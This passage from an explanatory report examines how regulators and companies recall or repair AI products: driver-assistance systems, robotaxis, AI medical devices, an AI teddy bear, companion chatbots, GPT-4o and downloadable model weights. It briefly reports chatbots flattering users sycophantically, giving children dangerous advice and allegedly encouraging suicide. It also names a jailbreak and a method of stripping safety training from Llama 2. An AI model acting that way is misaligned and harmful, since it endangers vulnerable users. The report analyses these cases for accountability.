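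NHTSA opened its recall query in April 2024, four months after Tesla filed the recall (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update, of the same three types as before: nine frontal collisions, six on slippery roads and five after an accidental steering override. This count can't show whether the crash rate had fallen, because nobody had published how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA's research center produced stronger evidence by testing the software with the cabin camera covered. Staff could find no difference between the old and new versions in how driver warnings began.

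Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" Tesla had much analysis showing that the changes would improve safety. NHTSA asked Tesla for such analysis. It also asked why Tesla had released separate updates to reduce skidding and turn-lane crashes instead of including them in the recall. The query began more than two and a half years ago, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion.

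NHTSA has begun investigating Tesla's more advanced system, "Full Self-Driving", which also requires a driver's supervision. In October 2025 it opened a case on about 2.9 million cars after 58 incidents in which the cars ran red lights, drove the wrong way or broke other traffic laws (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025)). The count later rose to at least 80 (32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*). Electrek reported that the case was still open in March 2026, when NHTSA moved a separate investigation, into how the system performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis.

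Tesla had developed an update for the visibility problem, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes under investigation, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

### Why these repairs are hard to check

Remote updates can work well. NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's power steering in June 2026, after the company used one to deal with voltage irregularities and stress on a circuit board (Quartz). The engineers knew which part was failing and why, so they could measure whether the new software protected it. A fix to learned behavior is much harder to check, partly because the situations that trigger the fault may be rare.

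Suppose Waymo wanted to show that its cars fail at fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the fleet met 500 stopped buses each school day, this would take 60 school days, or about 12 weeks. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, which would take more than half a school year. A rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't a very strict standard, since the fleet would pass a bus illegally about once a month.

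Private tests are usually far too small to show that a fault is gone. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. If each car had approached a bus once a minute without a mistake, the 480 approaches would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 160, and only in a parking lot without traffic or children. The district recorded two or three more violations afterwards. A test like this can still help find faults and collect data on how different buses look.

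A repair can also cause trouble elsewhere. If engineers make a car less likely to move near school buses, it might not pass an empty one parked outside a depot, or it might block an ambulance coming up behind it. The feature that went wrong in Waymo's cars was meant to keep them from blocking other vehicles, and a change to a different part of the software made it dangerous. The company therefore has to retest many situations that seem unrelated to the repair.

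Often the developer also doesn't fully know the cause. Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved toward a single learned model that handles driving from start to finish, though Waymo hasn't confirmed this. He expects such a model to do well in ordinary traffic but to be hard to correct in unusual cases. Engineers who find one reason for a failure can easily stop looking for others, whatever the design. The recurring entries into freeway construction zones suggest that this happened there too.

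Repeated attempts at a software fix are acceptable if each failure does little damage. Tesla needed six updates to improve Smart Summon, which lets a car drive itself across a parking lot to its owner. NHTSA closed its investigation without a recall because the 159 incidents had caused only minor property damage (Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*). Six attempts would be too many for a fault that endangers children getting off a bus.

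### What would count as proof of a repair?

A developer should write down its tests and the pass mark before it sees the results. For school buses, the tests could include a replay of every recorded violation in simulation, plus new situations with different buses, lighting and traffic. The developer should keep some recordings out of the training data, because a model may pass a test on a video it trained on without having learned the general rule. The developer should also explain what caused each known violation. If Waymo had been required to do this for all 19 Austin violations, it would have had to explain the ones that its recall report didn't cover.

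Next, the company should publish how often the fault occurred before and after the repair, with the number of encounters and the software version. NHTSA already asks for much of this in its letters. It asked Waymo for the number of school bus encounters and the measures Waymo used to judge safety. It asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. But NHTSA asked these questions during an investigation, when the cars had been back in use for weeks or months. The company should have to answer them at the start, in its recall report, and should update the answers for at least a year.

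Such figures can be informative fairly quickly when a fault is common. At Austin's original rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would have been reasonable evidence of an improvement, since an unchanged rate would produce them only one time in 20. It would take much longer to show that the fault was nearly gone.

The third requirement is that someone outside the company checks the result. NHTSA did this when it tested the Autopilot warnings itself, and it found a problem that Tesla's completion rate couldn't show. Austin's bus cameras are better in one respect, because they record ordinary traffic and Waymo doesn't control them. Koopman suggests letting school districts witness the validation of the next fix, which would help most in cities without bus cameras.

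Requiring all this proof need not delay repairs, though companies could reasonably raise that objection. A company can install the update as soon as it passes basic tests and keep a temporary restriction in place while the evidence comes in. Waymo was right to send out its school bus fix quickly, but it kept driving at school hours on the assumption that the fix had worked, and by December 1 it had good reason to doubt that. Stopping for eight hours a day would have kept its cars off the road during both rush hours, so a narrower limit might have been fairer. Koopman notes that the district publishes its bus stops and estimated times, and Waymo could have used them to keep its cars off those streets until the violations stopped.

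## What do recalls of medical AI show?

Companies have recalled about one in 20 of the AI medical devices that the FDA has authorized, often within a year or two of authorization. Devices without a published clinical study have a worse recall record than those with one. But most of the recalled devices combine software with hardware, so many of the recalls may have nothing to do with AI. Injuries from a wrong diagnosis are also hard to trace to a program. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that medical AI is safe.

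### How AI devices reach the US market

Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports 1,614 devices on the FDA's AI list in September 2026. About three quarters are radiology devices, such as programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan. The FDA authorized 335 of them in 2025, more than in any earlier year. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the list is incomplete because the agency compiles it from product codes and device summaries.

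About 96% of the devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective. Makers can usually show this without a new clinical trial. Another 40 devices took the De Novo route, for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence and is meant for high-risk devices.

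Comparing a new device with an older one is a reasonable test for small changes to a familiar product. A company that fits a new screen to an ultrasound machine shouldn't have to run a trial. But the older device, called the predicate, may contain no AI even when the new one does, as Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters for *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

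Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argues that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next when companies cite earlier devices as predicates. Suppose one company gets clearance for a program that lets doctors outline the heart by hand on an ultrasound image. Another company then gets clearance for a model that draws the outline itself, citing the hand-drawing program as its predicate, and a competitor later cites that model. Perhaps nobody in this chain has tested a model on patients unlike those in its training data, which was never a concern with the hand-drawing program.

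Lunde looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrolls patients and follows them over time. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Requiring evidence on such outcomes is too strict for some products, since a program that measures a heart chamber mainly needs to measure it correctly. But the requirement is fair for a program that is supposed to save lives by catching a disease earlier, because accuracy alone can't show whether patients do better, as with the Epic sepsis alert.

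### Approving updates in advance

A company that wants to significantly change a device after authorization generally needs a new submission to the FDA, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. This is a slow way to update a model that its maker could retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets companies describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. It published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

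In a plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, validate and install them, and assesses their likely effects, as Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For example, a company that makes heart-monitoring software might plan to retrain its model once a year on new recordings. It could commit to releasing a new version only if that version catches at least as many dangerous rhythms as the old one, overall and in each age group. It would also have to consider whether a version with fewer false alarms might miss more real events.

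If the retrained model passes, the company can install it without asking the FDA again. Some changes still need a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. An obvious example would be offering the software for children when the FDA had authorized it only for adults.

These plans remove a bad incentive, because a company that faces months of review for every update may prefer to leave a mediocre model in place. The drawback is that the company scores the test itself, although the FDA approves the test. If the company uses the same recordings to check every version, its engineers will gradually learn what it takes to pass, and the results will become a worse guide to how the model performs on new patients. The plan should therefore require fresh test data.

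### How many AI devices have companies recalled?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a short study in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. These devices accounted for 182 recall events, but the researchers counted a recall once for each device it covered, so one fault in a family of products could produce several events.

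Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. Another 14 involved physical hazards, and 13 involved biochemical hazards. A learned model could cause a diagnostic error, but so could a faulty sensor. A model is unlikely to cause a biochemical hazard.

About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. Reuters mistook the doubled share of early recalls for a doubled recall rate. The comparison with other devices exaggerates the difference, because many of the AI devices hadn't been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Mesko's yearly counts show that nearly three quarters of the AI devices authorized by the end of 2023 dated from 2020 or later.

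At the end of the study, 108 of the recall events were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall stays open until the FDA formally closes it, which can happen well after the company has made the repair, so patients were not necessarily still exposed to the fault.

The finding that attracted most attention was that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Lee and colleagues read the FDA's public summary of each device to see whether the company had reported a test on patients or on stored patient data. For devices from publicly traded companies, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high.

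The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. This is a weak response. The FDA, which is part of the department, publishes both the device list and the recall database, so the department could do its own count.

### Does skipping clinical tests cause recalls?

A lack of validation plausibly leads to recalls, because a company that never tests its model on real patients will find some faults only after release. But the study by Lee and colleagues can't establish this. "No reported validation" means only that the public summary mentions none, so a company may have tested its device thoroughly and kept the results private. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. On Lunde's figures, however, neither have nearly all other AI devices, including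 those never recalled.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But company size could also produce this link, because large companies sell more units, which gives a fault more chances to appear, and have bigger departments for handling complaints.

A newer study points to hardware as another explanation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43, or 4.8%. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days.

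| Type of device | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

In the raw figures, devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one, which supports Lee and colleagues. But the difference in recall rate between standalone software and software combined with hardware is almost twice as large, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for it. For example, an MRI scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for a cooling fault, and its maker may have had no reason to run a clinical study of the scanner.

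The link between recalls and missing studies became much weaker once Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors. They estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year if it had no clinical study, compared with 3.7% if it had one. When information about a study was missing, the recall rate at any given time was 1.39 times as high. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real.

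Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because they also controlled for the kinds of problem that users and companies reported after the devices went on sale. If poor testing leads to more problems, and the problems lead to recalls, then controlling for the problems leaves part of the effect of poor testing out of the estimate. The true effect probably lies between the two studies' estimates, though neither study can show where.

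A third project, *PROACTIVE-AI*, developed a tool for predicting which devices will be recalled, and found that the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the most useful predictor. *PROACTIVE-AI* presents this as agreement between two independent methods, but the tool was built on the data that Lee and colleagues had collected, so any bias in those data affects both.

### A heart monitor that found the problem and told nobody

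Individual cases show more clearly what went wrong. One of the most serious involved a fault in ordinary software. Philips runs a service for patients who wear a heart sensor at home. Software analyzes the recordings, and technicians review the events it finds and alert the patient's doctor if necessary. The FDA's recall record for this software, *Monitoring Service Application (MSA)*, says that an analysis step was disabled, so some events between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician.

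The algorithm had already identified some of these events as dangerous, including ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The FDA knows of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the fault. It put the recall in Class I, the most serious category. The recall affected nearly 41,300 customers, according to MedTech Dive. Philips told Cardiovascular Business that the cause was a "software configuration issue" (*FDA announces recall after Philips heart monitor software failed to send alerts*).

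The algorithm was detecting the rhythms, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed this fault. Comparing the number of events the software detected each day with the number that reached technicians might have revealed it in much less than two years.

The remedy also differed from that of a vehicle recall. Philips gave doctors a list of patients who might be affected and offered to reanalyze their recordings. It didn't need to take back hardware or send out new software, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts*. A robotaxi company that repairs its software needs to protect only future passengers, but a company whose software has missed diagnoses also has to find past patients, who may have an untreated disease and not know it. Philips left it to doctors to tell these patients, so those who had changed doctors could easily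 have heard nothing.

### When the learned model may be at fault

Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which doctors implant under the skin, are closer to a test of a learned model. They use AI to screen out false alerts, and Medtronic says the AI greatly reduces them while keeping the true ones. Any such filter will sometimes reject a real event, and Medtronic acknowledges in its product literature that its model can misclassify abnormal rhythms.

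Reuters found at least 16 reports to the FDA that the monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic replied that it had reviewed all 16, that the device had missed only one event, and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the other reports to the way data were displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of them. It declined to explain every case fully.

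Even a confirmed miss wouldn't prove that the monitor is defective. A single broken wire is a defect, but a detection model has an expected error rate, and a single miss may be within it. The model is defective if it misses more events than its maker promised, or if it consistently misses them in one group of patients. Finding that out requires knowing how many real events the monitors had processed, and the reports don't include this number.

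Another report, from June 2025, alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, "wrongly labels fetal structures". If so, the model itself was wrong. The report didn't describe any injury, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue". A mislabeled image is less dangerous if a sonographer notices the error, but the program would then save little time.

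The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, when it had been on the market for about three years. Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and one of them alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify that claim.

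Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the injuries to TruDi or its AI. The increase in reports doesn't prove a link. Surgeons may have used the system far more after 2021, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Acclarent said the new AI feature identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points. A navigation system has to track the surgeon's instruments with or without AI, so a wrong position could come from the older tracking technology, the new software, or the way they work together.

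But the increase is too large to dismiss. Integra could help settle the question by publishing the number of operations before and after the change, and the logs from the operations in which patients were injured.

### Why harm is hard to see

The FDA's database of problem reports was not designed to track AI. Ren and colleagues had to search it by company and device name, because its code for software problems doesn't distinguish AI from conventional programs. Reuters found 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's AI list, but only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others are surely about hardware such as cables and batteries, but some may involve an AI error that the person reporting it didn't recognize.

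Many problems never reach the database. Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries, but they found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. Near misses are normally far more common than injuries, so the people who use these devices probably report very few of the near misses that occur.

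Doctors are also involved in the decision. If a program misses a tumor and the radiologist accepts its result, the hospital will probably record a human error, even though the mistake was partly the program's. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, a deliberately biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians an explanation of its output didn't significantly reduce this effect.

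Doctors can also prevent harm. Reviewers who assessed a language model's advice in 16 Kenyan clinics found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm related to the model. Clinicians may have ignored the worst advice, or good advice may have offset it. Two weeks is also too short to reveal a missed cancer.

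Delays in discovering errors are a problem throughout medical AI, because recalls will tend to catch devices that fail visibly and overlook those whose inaccuracy is harder to notice. A false alarm is obvious within hours, because someone orders a test and it comes back negative. A missed tumor may be discovered two years later at another hospital, where nobody knows which program read the original scan or which version it was.

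### Should the FDA review more AI, or less?

In January 2026 the FDA reduced what it reviews by revising its guidance on software that advises clinicians. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against some programs that give a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the clinician can review the reasons for the recommendation. The agency had treated such programs as devices.

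A practical argument for spending less time on simple advice programs is that it leaves FDA reviewers more time for software that guides a surgeon's instruments. The agency has more AI devices to review and fewer experts to do it. Agency insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that another unit of about 30 lost a third of its staff. Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The health department says it applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices and is still recruiting.

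The argument against the exemption is that it relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, and the study of 457 clinicians suggests that they often don't, even when they are shown an explanation. If the FDA doesn't treat a program as a device, its maker also doesn't have the usual duties to report injuries and recalls, so the program's failures will be even harder to find. This may be acceptable for low-risk advice, but not for a program that recommends whether to treat a possible stroke.

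Generative AI will force the FDA to decide how far its review should extend. According to Mesko, no device on the FDA's list used it as of September 2026. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

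Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups are right about the model itself, which a small clinic cannot test. But hospitals choose the alert settings, the staffing and the patients, and they should remain responsible for those choices, because even an accurate program can do harm if nobody has time to respond to it.

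Lee and colleagues propose testing devices on patients before clearance, or granting clearances that lapse unless further evidence shows the devices work. Compulsory trials would delay useful products, and their results could be out of date by the next update. Expiring clearances are more promising, because the company could collect the evidence while doctors use the device, and half of the recalls in the study by Ren and colleagues came within about 15 months. Hospitals could lose a good program because its maker couldn't afford the study, so the FDA would need to allow extensions.

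A cheaper reform would require every AI device to record how many patients it has processed with each software version, and require companies to publish the totals. Software can count its own uses automatically. With those figures, researchers could have compared TruDi's injury rate before and after 2021, and compared Medtronic's 16 reports with the total number of alerts.

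## Can a chatbot, an AI toy or a downloadable model be withdrawn?

How completely a company can withdraw an AI product depends mainly on where the model runs. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off for every user within hours. A toy company can stop selling a talking bear just as fast, but the bears it has already sold stay in people's homes. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone who downloaded them can keep using them, whatever the developer or a regulator decides.

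### The talking bear Kumma

The Singapore company FoloToy sold a teddy bear called Kumma online for $99.99. A speaker zipped inside the bear sent the child's words over the internet to a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, and read out the reply. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear for its annual report on toy safety, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The bear's answers explained where to find knives, matches and plastic bags, and how to use them, according to The Washington Times (2025). It would also talk about sex at length, and it had no setting for the user's age.

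The testers were adults who deliberately raised some of these subjects, so their results show what the bear could say but not how often a child would hear it. Still, the bear needed less prompting than they expected. A small child might well ask where the matches are, so a toy maker can't dismiss that question as misuse.

FoloToy and OpenAI both acted within days. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, said the company had withdrawn Kumma and all its other AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit (CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*). OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025).

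FoloToy had only stopped sales, although news stories called this a recall. OpenAI's suspension could affect bears already in homes, because a toy that depends on OpenAI's servers can't answer once OpenAI cuts it off. An ordinary parts supplier doesn't have this control over products already sold. But a toy maker can get around a suspension by connecting the same bear to another company's model.

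AFP reported in *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* that Kumma was back on sale before the end of November. FoloToy said it had spent a week reviewing, testing and strengthening its safeguards. A week may be enough to block the subjects in PIRG's report, but it is very little time to look for others. Even if FoloToy had run 3,000 realistic test conversations without a dangerous answer, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, if 1,000 bears each had one conversation a day, there would be about one dangerous answer every day. The tests would also need to include long conversations, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models' safeguards can become less reliable over many exchanges.

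FoloToy withdrew the bear because of a consumer group's report, not a regulator's order. Lawmakers have moved slowly since then. The EU adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation in late 2025 that requires manufacturers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, but it applies only from August 2030. California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on toys with chatbots in January 2026.

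Bad publicity may have done more. Mattel delayed its AI toys in December 2025. Enough Is Enough's *EIE Commends Mattel for Delaying Release of AI Toys* (2025) attributes the delay to public concern about products such as Kumma and to the group's campaign. A campaign group has an interest in claiming a victory, but the explanation is plausible because a company as well known as Mattel has far more to lose from a scandal than FoloToy did.

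### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them designed by other users. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats with these characters for users under 18 by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Adults kept the full service, so this was a scope restriction, not a withdrawal.

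Character.AI was facing several lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). This remains an allegation. The parties settled the Florida case over a 14-year-old's death, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused it. Restricting chats for under-18s doesn't prove the claim either, because a company may drop a service to limit its legal costs. Causation is also hard to establish from a chat log alone, since a chatbot may worsen a teenager's distress, but distress that began elsewhere may also lead a teenager to spend hours chatting.

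The restriction works only if the company can tell who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the announcement, but that it also raised questions about the planned age checks. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Then 10,000 minors would keep their access, and 45,000 adults would have to prove their age or lose theirs. A stricter check would miss fewer minors but flag more adults.

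Withdrawing a chatbot can itself be dangerous. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that minors who lost an AI companion too suddenly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* (2025)). She was making a prediction rather than reporting a measured effect, but the concern is reasonable for people who talk to the same character every day. Robotaxi companies don't have an equivalent problem, because a stranded passenger can take another taxi.

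Character.AI phased out minors' use of its chatbots over about four weeks, with a daily limit that started at two hours. Doctors reduce the dose of some sedatives gradually for a similar reason, because stopping suddenly can harm patients. But if the families are right that the product is dangerous, the company left minors exposed to it for another month. A gradual exit is therefore easiest to justify when the company also watches for users in crisis and directs them to human help.

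### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first did so in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers because so many users objected. Some had become attached to the model's agreeable style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Others told the company they needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, to a new model. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it didn't reverse the decision.

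OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. But ChatGPT has so many users that several hundred thousand people may have lost a model they preferred.

By then OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more cases, blaming GPT-4o for four suicides and for severe delusions in other users. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

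OpenAI has admitted that the version of GPT-4o it rolled back in April 2025 was sycophantic, which is a narrower claim than these lawsuits make. The admission shows that the kind of behavior the families describe was possible. Because that version was available for only a few days, the admission doesn't establish that GPT-4o caused any of the deaths.

The retirement was also limited to ChatGPT. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, the connection other companies use to build products on its models. A company could therefore keep selling a companion app or a teddy bear that used GPT-4o. If OpenAI had retired the model because it was dangerous, leaving it in the API would have been hard to defend.

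One reason to keep old models in the API is that other companies' products stop working without them. The day after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, a customer of Microsoft's cloud service asked on a support forum whether a related model would soon be withdrawn there too, "before my prod [live product] goes down" (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). OpenAI has offered organizations temporary access to some older models to give them time to adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

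A product has to be retested when its underlying model is replaced, because test results for one model don't carry over to the next. If a supplier withdraws a model with two weeks' notice, a clinic whose triage assistant depends on it may have to either use an untested replacement or go without the assistant.

### A shutdown without notice

In June 2026, a government order forced Anthropic to disable its two newest models without notice. The company had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public three days before the order. The export control directive, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Shortly after midnight, Fortune reported that the company had disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic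 disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Americans lost access only because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's other models had stayed online, so customers could switch to those.

The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the government took a widely used product offline for almost three weeks over a small risk. But Anthropic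 is not a neutral judge, and it concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. Officials may also have feared that others could extend a narrow technique to more serious attacks.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government can therefore make a company switch off a chatbot very quickly, but through a power meant to keep technology from foreigners. That power is poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that gives Americans lethal advice about drug doses, and it wouldn't work against a company that could check its users' nationality.

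### Why nobody can call back published weights

The weights of a downloadable model are a set of files, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy them and run the model without an internet connection. The developer has no server to switch off and usually doesn't know who has the files.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and removed them about a day later, because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, a routine part of Microsoft's release process. People had already downloaded the files and soon posted copies elsewhere. If Microsoft had offered the model only on its own servers, it could have switched the model off, run the test and switched it back on.

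A corrected version doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who prefers the faulty model can keep it. They can also remove safeguards that worked. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The developer and the sites that distribute its model can still reduce the danger. They can take down the official copy, warn users and publish a safer version. The developer can also change the license for new users, which may influence businesses but not criminals. Cloud companies can refuse to run the faulty model. This matters most for the largest models, which most people use through a cloud service because running them takes many expensive chips. It does little about a small model that runs on a laptop or inside a toy.

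The permanence of published weights also has advantages. A hospital that downloads a model can test one version thoroughly and keep using it without sending patients' records to another company. The supplier can't retire that copy with two weeks' notice, nor can a government switch it off overnight. Outside researchers can also study the model in ways that a hosted service rarely allows.

A developer could still provide these benefits if it first offered a model as a hosted service for some months, fixed the faults that appeared, and then published the weights. This would catch faults that appear in ordinary use, such as the sycophancy in GPT-4o. It wouldn't show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so the developer would have to test that separately before publishing the weights.

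### What the European Commission can demand

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The AI Act gives the European Commission, not national authorities, the power to supervise companies that provide these models. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

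If a provider ignores a request to withdraw a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider promises measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and leave the model on the market.

The duties behind this power depend on the model. According to a European Commission Q&A, all providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must write technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk", mainly the most capable models, must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

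The Commission can require a provider to reduce risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. For withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". That wording gives the Commission considerable freedom, but it also leaves providers plenty of room to challenge a decision in court.

To evaluate a model, the European Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through an API or to its source code. An implementing regulation it adopted in 2026 sets out the procedure. Such an evaluation is a stronger basis for a decision than a company's own description of its tests.

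The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. In the four months since, it doesn't appear to have used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model, though the threat of a request may influence companies in private. It is too early to tell how quickly the Commission would act in an emergency.

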